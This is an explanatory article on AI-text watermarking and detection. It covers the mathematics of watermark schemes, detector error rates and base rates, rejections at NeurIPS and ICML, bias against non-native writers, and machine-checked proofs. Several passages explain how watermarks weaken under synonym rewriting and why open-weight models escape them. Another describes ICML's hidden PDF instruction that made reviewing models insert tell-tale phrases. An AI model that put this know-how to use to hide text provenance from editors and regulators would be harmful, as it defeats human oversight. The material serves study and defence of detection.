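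The calculation assumes that the tokens provide independent evidence. A phrase that occurs ten times produces the same numbers each time, so a well-designed detector counts it once. Proofs often repeat phrases like "for every *x* in *X*", so a proof probably has less to count than an essay of the same length.

Aaronson's rule also makes a model produce the same text every time it gets the same prompt and key, and a model that repeats a phrase can get stuck in a loop. Sander and colleagues restore some variety by switching at random between two keys.

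### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind published a different solution, SynthID-Text, in *Nature*, in 2024. It picks each token in a small knockout tournament:

1. The program draws several candidates using the model's own probabilities. The same token can come up more than once.
2. The key and the last few tokens give every token a score of 0 or 1 for each round.
3. The candidates meet in pairs. The one with the higher score goes through, and a coin toss settles ties.
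4. The winners meet in the next round, with new scores, until only one candidate is left. The program writes that token.

Suppose a tournament has one round and two candidates, and "hence" and "so" are equally likely to be drawn as each candidate. If the key scores "hence" 1 and "so" 0, "hence" wins unless both candidates are "so", so its chance is 75%. If the scores are reversed, its chance is 25%, and if they are equal, it is 50%. These chances average 50%, the same as in the unmarked model. Because the key shifts the odds without deciding the result, the same prompt can still produce different answers.

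The detector averages the scores of the tokens in the text. Unmarked text averages 0.5. In the example, the winner's average score is 0.625, since it has a 1 three quarters of the time when the candidates are different tokens and half the time when they are the same. More rounds add evidence, but each adds less than the one before because the surviving candidates are increasingly alike. If the model is certain of the next token, all the candidates are the same and the average stays at 0.5.

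Google tested the method on nearly 20 million Gemini responses. According to Anthropic, which uses a version of it for Claude, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between watermarked and unwatermarked responses.

OpenAI's textGrain, released in October 2026, also lets a key shift the odds of word choices. Xiang Li, first author of its technical report, gave an example in an interview with Fan Xiaoli (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. If a model is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold", half the keys might raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%. textGrain adds a budget, measured in entropy, for how much of the model's randomness the key may use up.

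### Why exact text carries less of the mark

The amount of text a watermark needs is easiest to work out for an older, simpler scheme. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed using the key to pick a "green" set of tokens before each word and making the model somewhat more likely to choose from it. Unlike the other schemes, this one changes the model's probabilities. The detector only has to count green tokens.

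Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step. In unmarked text of *T* tokens, about *T*/2 are green, with a standard deviation of √*T*/2. If the detector finds *G* green tokens, it calculates

*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / (√*T*/2),

which is the number of standard deviations by which *G* exceeds the expected number. Now take 200 tokens, each of them a free choice, with 60% green. That gives 120 green tokens where the detector expects 100, and *z* is 20/7.07, or 2.8. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 430 times.

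If only a fifth of the tokens are free choices, the watermark can affect 40 of them. It makes 24 of those green, and about 80 of the other 160 are green by chance, for a total of about 104, or 52%. This lowers *z* to 0.6, which more than a quarter of unmarked texts would reach. The excess of green tokens has shrunk from ten percentage points to two. Since *z* grows with the square root of the length, restoring its earlier value takes 25 times as much text, or 5,000 tokens.

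Much of this loss comes from the noise that the forced tokens add. A detector that could identify the free tokens could ignore the rest. It would then need only 200 free tokens, which a text of 1,000 tokens would contain. Sander and colleagues' detector approximates this by using a second model to estimate how uncertain each token was, and giving the uncertain ones more weight.

The same thing happens with Aaronson's rule. The table gives its detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%, using the earlier assumption of one free choice for every ten words. It also assumes that each free choice is an even one between two words and that every other token is forced.

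| Text | Free choices | Detector counts all tokens | Detector knows which tokens were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph of 100 words | 10 | 3% | 14% |
| Proof of 400 words | 40 | 7% | 70% |
| Paper of 8,000 words | 800 | 94% | nearly 100% |

Real detectors should fall between the two columns if the invented rate of free choices is about right. A short proof could easily go undetected either way.

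A model has the least choice when it writes facts and formulas. Anthropic gives the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica* and the sum "2 + 2 =" as examples where the watermark has nothing to act on. *Entropy-Guided Watermarking for LLMs* (2025) makes the same point about quotations, since a model that reproduces "To be, or not to be" correctly cannot vary the words to mark them. Code is similar because changing a symbol may break the program, although comments can still carry a mark. In a proof, most of the mark must be in the sentences between the formulas and in choices of notation where more than one option was likely.

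Ordinary prose has more room for a watermark, but not much. Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) illustrates this with a 55-word paragraph in which eight words could easily have been different, and seven of those eight match the key. If each word had an even chance of matching, unmarked text would match at least seven about 3.5% of the time, so the paragraph would not meet a 1% false-positive threshold.

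In OpenAI's own tests, watermark detection depended on subject matter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that at a target false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. The rates for mathematics were "substantially lower". Mistral reports detecting 91–95% of 256-token responses at a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%, and ranks its method above SynthID-Text and textGrain. These are the company's own comparisons, and they don't show how well the method would work on proofs.

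A watermark also depends on how evenly the model spreads probability across wordings, which can be very uneven even when several wordings are correct. "Hence" and "so" may be equally good, but if a model writes "hence" 98% of the time, that choice adds only 0.08 to the expected score under Aaronson's rule, compared with 0.5 if it used each word half the time. A trained detector benefits from such habits, so the two methods may complement each other. A model that varied its phrasing as much as mathematicians do would be harder for a trained detector to catch, but its text could carry a stronger watermark.

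### Which models carry a watermark

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every. OpenAI had also developed a text watermark by then, but held it back because it might harm people who used its models for harmless purposes, including non-English speakers (TechRadar, *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it*).

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act now requires providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable and detectable form. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible" (quoted in United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*). The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market, as the Japanese company Timewell (2026) notes. A voluntary code of practice, with around 190 signatories, sets out how to comply. It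 exempts texts of under 200 tokens, or about 150 words, so it wouldn't cover many short proofs and abstracts.

Before the rule took effect, the European Commission commissioned an assessment of the available methods, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026). Puccetti concluded that no single method met all the requirements. Marks that survive editing are easier to misuse, because someone can alter a marked text and leave the provider's mark on words the model never wrote. Signed metadata is very hard to forge but easy to lose, for example when someone copies the text out of the file.

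Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in August 2026. It does so worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the marking to one region. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models that support the watermark, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, including when people use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. The list includes Claude Opus 5.5, whose proofs Huang and colleagues' detectors missed more than half the time before retraining, so Anthropic might be able to recognise some proofs that those detectors can't. Anthropic's two explanations of the watermark give no detection rates.

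OpenAI has been more cautious. On 5 October, its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* called text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. OpenAI said it would watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding assistant Codex for eligible users in the EU over the following weeks. A month later, Timewell could not confirm that the watermark had reached individual users. Developers anywhere can turn it on for some models through OpenAI's API, but it is off by default. Most text that ChatGPT writes for authors in countries such as the United States or India therefore probably has no watermark.

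Outsiders mostly can't check for either company's mark. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) said this was true for most people in late November. Anthropic's detector is in a private preview for organisations such as regulators, news media, independent researchers and educational institutions, and for some businesses that must check their own output. OpenAI lets approved researchers and expert organisations apply for access, and decides case by case. Li told Fan that unlimited public access would help people who want to remove the mark.

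Even an editor with access would need a separate detector for each company, because each company uses its own key. Puccetti suggests a central service that would send a text to every participating provider. As with the 23 detectors that Nakajima and Mizuno combined, each provider would then need a stricter threshold to keep false alarms down, and would miss more watermarked text.

### What a mark shows, and what its absence shows

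A detected watermark means that a particular company's model probably processed the text. It is better evidence of that than a trained detector's verdict, because the watermark's false-positive rate is known in advance and doesn't vary with the writer's style. But it is very weak evidence of who did the work. Anthropic states that the mark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

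A watermark doesn't show who found a proof. If a mathematician writes a proof in Chinese and has Claude translate it into English, Claude chooses every English word, so the translation can carry as strong a watermark as a proof that Claude found and wrote itself. A watermark also doesn't show that a proof is correct or that its text is unchanged. Someone could flip an inequality sign in a watermarked proof, and the rest of the watermark would remain.

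The EU AI Act makes an exception for AI that only assists with standard editing, such as correcting grammar. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, complains that Claude marks proofread text anyway. The watermark is switched on while Claude proofreads, but light proofreading usually leaves too little of it to detect. When Claude copies an author's sentence, it has almost no choice about the next word, so only the few corrections can carry the mark. The harder case is when a model rewords enough of a draft to leave a detectable mark on work that is still mostly the author's.

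Failing to find a watermark shows much less than finding one. The text may be too short or contain too many formulas to carry a detectable mark. It may also come from a company that doesn't use watermarks, or from ChatGPT in a country where the watermark is off. A marked passage can also go undetected in a longer document. Suppose an author pastes 400 marked tokens, 60% of them green, into a paper of 4,000 tokens. The passage alone has a *z* of 4, but the whole paper has a *z* of only 1.3. Sander and colleagues' detector searches for marked stretches within a document, and it still detected them with high confidence when they made up only a tenth of the text.

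Rewriting weakens the watermark quickly. In OpenAI's tests on passages of 400 tokens, detection fell from 92% to 66% after the testers replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and to 17% after they replaced 25%. An author or copy editor who revises a draft thoroughly could have the same effect without meaning to. Li expects the watermark to be useful mainly against people who paste a model's text without changing it.

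The largest gap in watermarking is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The watermarks described here are applied by the program that draws each token, and people who run a model on their own computer control that program. Puccetti recommends building the mark into the model's weights instead, but notes that this is harder with open-weight models because users can train them further. A watermark can therefore keep text recognisable as AI-written after all other differences from human writing have disappeared, but only if the author used a provider that applies one.

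## What a detector's verdict shows about one paper

The probability that AI wrote a flagged paper depends on both the detector's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of submissions that are AI-written. An editor can't use the detection rate as that probability, because it is the share of AI-written papers that the detector flags, not the share of flagged papers that are AI-written.

Schnell gives an example in which a detector flags 95% of AI-written texts, but only about 16% of the texts it flags are AI-written. The detector flags 5% of human texts, and 1% of all texts are AI-written. Out of 10,000 papers, 100 are then AI-written, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 human papers, so only 95 of the 590 flagged papers are AI-written. If half of all papers were AI-written, 95% of the papers flagged by the same detector would be AI-written.

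Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. For a base rate *π*, a detection rate *d* and a false-positive rate *f*,

P(AI | flagged) = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

P(AI | not flagged) = *π*(1 − *d*) / (*π*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *π*)(1 − *f*)).

A flag multiplies the odds of AI authorship by *d*/*f*, the same likelihood ratio that applied to fabricated references. In Schnell's example the ratio is 19, so odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99.

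### When a detector misses most AI papers

Current commercial detectors tend to miss AI text rather than flag human text by mistake. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed about 80% of the newest model's rewrites. Suppose a detector catches 20% of AI papers and flags 0.02% of human ones, and that 20% of submissions are AI-written, close to Huang and colleagues' estimate for mathematics proofs on arXiv.

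Out of 10,000 papers, 2,000 are AI-written, and the detector flags 400 of them. It also flags one or two of the 8,000 human papers, so more than 99% of flagged papers are AI-written. But the roughly 9,600 unflagged papers include 1,600 written by AI, so a clean result only lowers the editor's estimate of the chance that a paper is AI-written from 20% to about 17%.

In the table, the base rate stays at 20% and the false-positive rate at 0.02%, while the detection rate falls, as it might if AI-written prose became harder to detect.

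| Detection rate | Chance that a flagged paper is AI-written | Chance that an unflagged paper is AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 99.6% | 16.7% |
| 1% | 92.6% | 19.8% |
| 0.1% | 55.6% | 20.0% |

A flag stays informative as long as the detector flags AI papers much more often than human ones, even if it misses most AI papers. But in that case, passing the detector is weak evidence that a person wrote the paper. So as AI writing improves, detectors could become unable to clear an author well before their flags become worthless.

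This depends on the false-positive rate staying tiny, and one flag in 5,000 is too little data to estimate that rate precisely. Nakajima and Mizuno's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0005% to 0.11%. At 0.11%, a flag in the second example would still be right 98% of the time. But if the detector wrongly flagged 2% of papers by authors who write in a particular way, a flag on one of their papers would be right only 71% of the time.

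### Rejections at NeurIPS

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS required papers in its 2026 position-paper track to be substantially written by people, with AI used only for copy-editing and similar small changes. NeurIPS (2026) explains how the track's chairs enforced the rule with Pangram. The detector splits a paper into windows of text, flags each window to which it gives a probability above 0.75, and reports the share of windows flagged. A score of 100% means that it flagged every window. It does not mean that AI wrote every word, or that the paper is certain to be AI-written. (Schnell makes a similar point about any detector that reports "98% AI-generated". The number could be a rescaled score or a share of sentences, and it could only be the probability of AI authorship if it took a base rate into account.)

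With Pangram's default windows of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of submissions scored at least 90%. Pangram can flag a window that size when AI wrote only part of it, so the chairs switched to windows of about 100 words, and the share fell to 12.7%. The smaller windows also missed more AI writing. All ten position papers that ChatGPT had written for a test scored at least 90% with the default windows, but only seven did with the smaller ones.

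The chairs then combined the scores with other evidence.

| Pangram score | Further condition | Outcome | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected without appeal | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several single-author papers, at least one scoring this high, or had another paper rejected without review | Rejected without appeal | 79 |
| 50% or more | The author declared no AI use or made no declaration | Rejected without appeal | 22 |
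| 80% to 90% | None | Asked for evidence | 123 |

The chairs rejected the first three groups, 178 submissions or 18.4% of the total, without review and allowed no appeal "under standard circumstances". For the other 123 submissions, authors had until 15 June to supply a version history showing that they had developed the content before using AI, that AI edits had added nothing substantive, and that they had checked the result. The chairs' account dates from 2 June, so it does not include the outcomes of these appeals.

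False positives on purely human writing can't explain scores like these. The chairs also ran Pangram with its default windows on 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference held before ChatGPT came out, and none scored 50% or higher, compared with 70.5% of those in the position-paper track. The evidence against permitted copy-editing as an explanation is weaker. The chairs had GPT-5.5 edit ten passages of about 100 words in several permitted ways, and Pangram flagged none of the results. But a detector that flags 26% of passages edited in a given way would still flag none out of ten about one time in twenty.

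The third row of the table is the hardest to defend. An author who wrote every word would truthfully declare no AI use, and would then face a threshold of 50% instead of 90%. On its own, that declaration should lower the odds that the paper is AI-written, because honest authors are probably more likely than others to make it. The chairs presumably saw the declaration combined with a high score as a sign of dishonesty.

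The chairs argue that authors who use AI extensively but responsibly are often indistinguishable from those who break the rule, and that the research community shouldn't bear the burden of telling them apart.

### Rules at ICLR, ICML, journals and arXiv

Another machine-learning conference, ICLR, was more cautious. Its rules for 2026 said that papers with extensive, undisclosed AI use would be rejected (ICLR). ICLR (2026) later reported that, in practice, the organisers passed detector flags to the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, and rejected papers for citing works that don't exist. The reference checker also made many mistakes, such as flagging a paper that had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people looked at every paper with flagged references, and authors could appeal.

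For papers, ICLR currently relies on disclosure. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to say whether AI formulated mathematical claims, provided critical ingredients of a proof or helped to write one. It only recommends disclosing that AI drafted parts of the paper or edited it for readability. The rule for reviewers is stricter, and the organisers reserve the right to use detectors on reviews (ICLR).

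ICML 2026 rejected 497 papers because each had an author who was its designated reviewer and had used AI to write reviews after agreeing not to. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers identified these reviewers without an AI-text detector, by hiding an instruction in each submission's PDF that told any language model reading it to include two particular phrases in the review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of selecting any given pair was less than one in ten billion. A person also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden instruction.

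The organisers calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they had wrongly flagged even one review under the no-AI rule. The method misses anyone who removes the instruction or rewrites the model's answer, but it still caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. As in the second example, a hit is close to conclusive, but the lack of one is little evidence that the reviewer didn't use AI. Unlike a trained detector, the method doesn't depend on how models write, so better writing wouldn't weaken it.

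Some journals also screen submissions. PNAS Nexus lists Pangram among the tools for its editorial assessment, according to Nakajima and Mizuno.

arXiv can suspend authors for a year, but only on "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. Examples include invented references and a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier (2026)). Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, gave the reason that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in" the paper, as 404 Media reported. This standard protects honest authors well. But it depends on the kind of mistake that better models and a simple reference check will remove, so it will probably catch fewer and fewer AI-written papers.

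Since October 2026, arXiv has also limited every submitter to two papers a month, whether a person or an AI wrote them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limit a stopgap and reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by having different co-authors submit.

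### Who gets wrongly flagged

At arXiv's scale, even a very accurate detector would wrongly flag some human-written papers. If people wrote 80% of September's submissions, a false-positive rate of 0.02% would produce about six false flags that month. A plagiarism checker can show the passage an author allegedly copied. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, point out that an AI detector provides no such evidence, so the accused author has nothing to check or rebut.

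A low false-positive rate is also easy to misread. In October 2026, Pangram flagged almost all of the short story that had won the Caine Prize for African Writing, and the author said that the story was entirely their own work. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) quotes the company's claim of one false positive in 24,000 cases. That figure is the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly flags, not the probability that a flagged text is human-written. If 1% of stories were AI-written and the detector caught half of them, about one flag in 120 would be wrong. A flag would still be strong evidence, but the chance that it was wrong would be 200 times what the company's figure seems to suggest.

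The best-known evidence of bias is the 2023 test mentioned earlier, in which Weixin Liang and colleagues found an average false-positive rate of 61.3% on essays by non-native English speakers. Of the 91 essays, 89 were flagged as AI-written by at least one of the seven detectors, and 18 by all seven. At that average rate, even a detector that caught every AI essay would raise the probability that an essay was AI-written from 20% to only 29%. The detectors relied partly on how predictable the wording was, and people writing in a second language often use a narrower range of words. Schnell recounts that after ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, they looked more human to the detectors, and the average false-positive rate fell to 11.6%.

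A much larger test shows that some public detectors still have this problem. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 public detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company. The table gives false-positive rates for six of the detectors on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, before and after a native speaker edited them.

| Detector | Original manuscripts | After human editing |
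|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Editing more than halved MAGE's false positives and increased Fast-DetectGPT's by a quarter, although the author and findings of each paper stayed the same. Paying for editing may therefore make an author more or less likely to be falsely flagged, depending on which detector the journal uses. Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, so these rates don't separate the effect of writing in a second language from that of academic writing in general. They also didn't test Pangram or GPTZero.

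Commercial detectors have done far better on human text. Besides the results above, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 200 human texts from a public benchmark. A sample of 200 can't rule out a false positive rate of about 1.5%, and the developers may have trained on the benchmark. A low average rate also doesn't rule out bias. Nakajima and Mizuno's abstracts had been through a journal's editorial process, and neither their study nor the one by Karr and colleagues gave separate results for people writing in a second language.

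False-positive rates also rise when an institution acts on weaker verdicts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found low false-positive rates for both detectors' "AI" label. Counting GPTZero's "Mixed" labels and less confident verdicts as well made its false positives about ten times as common.

Autistic writers may be another group at risk. Some say that people and detectors mistake their formal or formulaic style for AI. Chambers and Kelley ran OpenAI's 2019 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts, and it flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. When they cut all posts to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is statistically significant but small. They inferred who was autistic from the forum, and results from a detector built for GPT-2 are weak evidence about current ones.

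Park and colleagues' RoBERTa detector appears to be the same one, and it flagged 93% of academic manuscripts. The type of text therefore seems to have mattered far more than the group the writer belonged to. A false-positive rate measured on Reddit posts would have badly misled a journal editor.

### Verdicts that change when a text is split

In July 2026 a reader accused the essayist Freddie deBoer of using AI because the detector Pangram had labelled a section of about 300 words in an old essay "100% AI" with high confidence. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) denies using AI and reports that Pangram labelled the whole essay of about 5,000 words "100% human", also with high confidence. Pangram also labelled the section human when he split it into smaller pieces. He could also get AI text labelled human by placing it inside human text, and human text labelled AI by placing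 it inside AI text.

The three verdicts can't all be true, but they aren't surprising from a detector. Pangram judges text in windows, and a new starting point or length changes what each window contains. Short pieces also contain less evidence. NeurIPS saw a similar effect when smaller windows cut the share of very high scores on the same papers by more than two-thirds.

Someone who can choose the excerpt also gets many chances at a false positive. If Pangram wrongly flagged 0.02% of 300-word passages, it would flag three or four of the roughly 17,000 passages in a thousand essays of about 5,000 words each. A critic who searched a prolific writer's archive could expect to find one. To avoid this, an editor should choose the unit of text before running the detector and use a false-positive rate measured on units of the same kind.

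### Estimating the share of AI text in a whole literature

A detector that can't clear individual papers may still give a good estimate of how many papers AI wrote. A researcher can use the detection rate to work out how many AI-written papers the detector missed, but an editor judging one paper needs to know whether that paper is among them.

If *r* is the share of papers that the detector flags, then *r* = *πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*, and so

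*π* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

In the second example, the detector flags 402 of 10,000 papers, or 4.02%. The formula gives 4.00/19.98, or 20%, which is correct. Chance would move this estimate by only about two percentage points either way, even though the detector leaves it uncertain whether any given unflagged paper is AI-written.

The vocabulary-based estimates described earlier use word frequencies instead of a detector. Suppose a word appears in 10% of human abstracts and 40% of AI ones. If it now appears in 16% of all abstracts, AI wrote (16 − 10)/(40 − 10), or 20%, of them. Finding the word in a single abstract would raise the probability that AI wrote it only from 20% to 50%. Nakajima and Mizuno cite an estimate by Liang and colleagues that models had modified up to 22% of the content of computer science papers by September 2024.

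The abstracts that Karr and colleagues collected allow a more recent, rougher estimate. Pangram flagged 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025 and none of the older ones. It caught 97.4% of abstracts that models wrote from the articles, so if all the AI abstracts were written that way, they make up about 15% of the recent ones. Pangram caught 64.4% of abstracts that models reworded from the authors' own, so if models only reworded, the share is about 23%. Lighter edits that Pangram seldom catches would raise the share further. The sample covers only 336 abstracts in four fields, so it can't represent science as a whole.

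These estimates will be wrong if the error rates are wrong. If the detector in the second example really caught 40% of AI papers, the same 402 flags would mean that AI wrote 10% of the papers, not 20%. A larger sample would not correct this error. The detection rate depends on which models authors use and how much they edit, and the false-positive rate may rise if people start to write more like models.

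Better AI writing also makes the estimates less precise. If the detection rate fell to 1%, the margin of error for 10,000 papers would grow from two percentage points to about nine. Getting it back to two would take around 230,000 papers, or nearly six months of arXiv submissions at September's rate.

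## How readers can judge technical work of unknown authorship

An editor who can't find out who wrote a paper still has to decide whether it is any good. Good writing used to be some evidence that the author had made an effort and knew the material, because explaining a hard subject precisely took a long time and people who didn't understand the subject could seldom do it. Writing quality was never a reliable guide, and Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, call it a very imperfect proxy for the care behind the research. But a reader could judge the prose in minutes, while checking the research might take weeks.

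Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all submissions are sound, and that 80% of the sound papers and 20% of the weak ones are well written. A well-written paper then has an 80% chance of being sound. If language models bring 95% of both groups up to the same standard, that chance falls to 50%, the same as for any submission, so good writing no longer helps a reader judge whether a paper is sound.

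### What cheap fluency did to 2.1 million preprints

Kusumegi and colleagues looked for this change in preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, the biology archive bioRxiv and SSRN. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then used the differences in word frequency between the originals and the rewrites to identify later abstracts that a model had probably helped to write. An author counted as an adopter from the first such paper onwards. They compared adopters' output before and after that point with that of similar authors who had not adopted. They left out the core AI fields, which were growing quickly anyway.

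Adopters posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. The increase was largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43% on arXiv and about 89% on the other two. For authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it ranged from 24% on arXiv to 46% on SSRN.

These figures may overstate the effect of the models. An author posts more abstracts in a productive year, and so has more chances to be counted as an adopter that year. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the date of adoption may depend on productivity and that their study does not establish causation.

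Their other main result concerns the link between writing and merit. They measured the complexity of the writing with the Flesch reading-ease score, reversed so that a higher number means harder text. The standard formula for reading ease is

206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

Text with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores about 43 on the Flesch reading-ease scale. Replacing ten words in every hundred with longer synonyms, such as "demonstrate" for "show", lowers the score to about 26 without changing the content.

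As a rough measure of merit, the researchers checked whether each preprint from 2023 onwards had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they did. The same pattern held in all three archives and in the reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the ICLR 2024 conference.

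Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-written language often disguises weak research. That is plausible, but some reviewers may also have recognised ChatGPT's style and marked papers down for it. The data also predate much stronger models. Whatever the cause, complex prose was a good sign in papers written without AI and a bad sign in papers written with it, so an editor can't use it to judge a paper of unknown authorship.

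Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely on the authors' reputations and institutions instead of the prose. Anonymous review protects less against this now that a model can often guess who wrote a paper. The alternatives are to check the work itself or to get better evidence about the author, and both take longer than reading the prose.

### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a computer can do much of the checking. An author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A reader then doesn't need to trust the author or follow the argument.

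Anthropic's December 2026 paper on the invariant subspace problem, signed by its model Claude, came with a proof of this kind. A bounded operator is a linear rule that moves the vectors of a space without stretching any by more than a fixed factor. An invariant subspace is a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent that the rule maps into itself, as a rotation does with its axis. The problem is whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, which has infinitely many dimensions but still has lengths and angles, has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator with no such subspace.

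A reader still has to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. For *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself expanded every definition in the Lean statement and confirmed that it concerned Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians had found counterexamples in the wider class of Banach spaces in the 1980s, so proving that one exists there would not have been new.

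The auditors also deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed, and the proof no longer passed. This was the correct result, because without that requirement the problem is easy and has the opposite answer. For any nonzero vector *x*, the finite linear combinations of *x*, *Tx*, *T*²*x* and so on, where *T* is the operator, form an invariant subspace that is always too small to fill the space. Finally, the auditors confirmed that three separately written kernels accepted the original proof and that it relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

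A Lean file may not state the theorem that its paper claims. OpenAI posted 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, some with Lean files, and about 38 of 290 files (13%) had this mismatch, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). A kernel would accept each of these files if its proof of the wrong statement was valid.

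A kernel check also doesn't show whether a theorem is new or worth proving. The mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers. Nor does a successful check mean that anyone understands the proof. Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with 17.4 million lines of Lean. Andrew Sutherland, who ran most of the checks, told NPR that nobody understands the proof, but that no other proof had given him as much confidence. The invariant subspace proof is much shorter, at under 4,000 lines, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published an explanation of the construction.

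The check doesn't show who wrote the proof either. A kernel would accept the same file if a mathematician had written it and Anthropic had put Claude's name on the paper. The evidence that Claude found the argument is Anthropic's account of the process. Anthropic reports that its researchers read and confirmed the work and improved the presentation.

Most of the effort falls on whoever writes the formal proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a team of AI agents took a little under two weeks and about six billion output tokens to formalise a theorem whose human proof was already known. Smaller results need far less. But the method works only for claims that can be deduced from axioms, which excludes nearly all of experimental science.

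### Data, code and replication

If an experimental paper comes with its data and code, a reader can run the code to check whether the reported numbers follow from the data, which may take an afternoon. This doesn't show that the data are real, because someone who invents a result can have a model write a dataset and a working analysis to go with it.

Replication, in which another team repeats the experiment and collects new data, is a much stronger test. Suppose that 10% of the hypotheses in a field are true, and that experiments give a positive result for 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. The chance that a hypothesis is true is 64% after one positive result and 97% after a second from an independent team.

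If the original authors or a model made up the first result, it provides no evidence, and the chance that the claim is true goes back to 10%. The replication alone still raises it to 64%. A reader who doubts the original paper can therefore rely on the replication, provided there is better evidence that someone really did that experiment. Few papers will ever be replicated, though, because repeating a study can take as long as the original did.

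### Questioning the author

Socrates complains in Plato's *Phaedrus* that questioning a written text only gets the same words back. Schnell uses this to explain why a detector is in a weaker position than the interrogator in Alan Turing's imitation game, who can choose each new question based on the last answer. For any way of choosing questions, the lowest possible average error is still (1 − TV)/2, where TV is now the total variation distance between the possible conversations with the two kinds of respondent. But the interrogator can choose questions that make this distance large, while an editor with a finished paper has no way to increase it.

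Someone reading a proof could ask its author where the argument uses a particular hypothesis, what goes wrong without it, or how the method handles a new example. Suppose an author who understands the proof answers such a question well 90% of the time, and one who doesn't understand it answers well 40% of the time. If the answers are independent, the first author answers three questions well 73% of the time and the second 6%. Three good answers would then multiply the odds that the author understands the proof by about 11.

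Questioning an author tests understanding, which may not be what the questioner wants to know. A mathematician who got a proof from a model and studied it for a week could answer every question, while the person who found a proof might answer badly in a second language or under time pressure. Schnell points out that an instructor often cares more about whether a student understands an argument than about how the essay was written. A prize committee, however, might care more about who found the argument.

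The questioner also has to know who is answering. An author on a video call can pass each question to a model and read out the reply, so the test works best in person. Questioning is practical for a doctoral thesis or a job interview, but it takes too long for screening preprints. Twenty minutes with one author of each of the 40,363 papers that arXiv received in September 2026 would take over 13,000 hours, or about a month of full-time work for 84 people.

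### Records and disclosure

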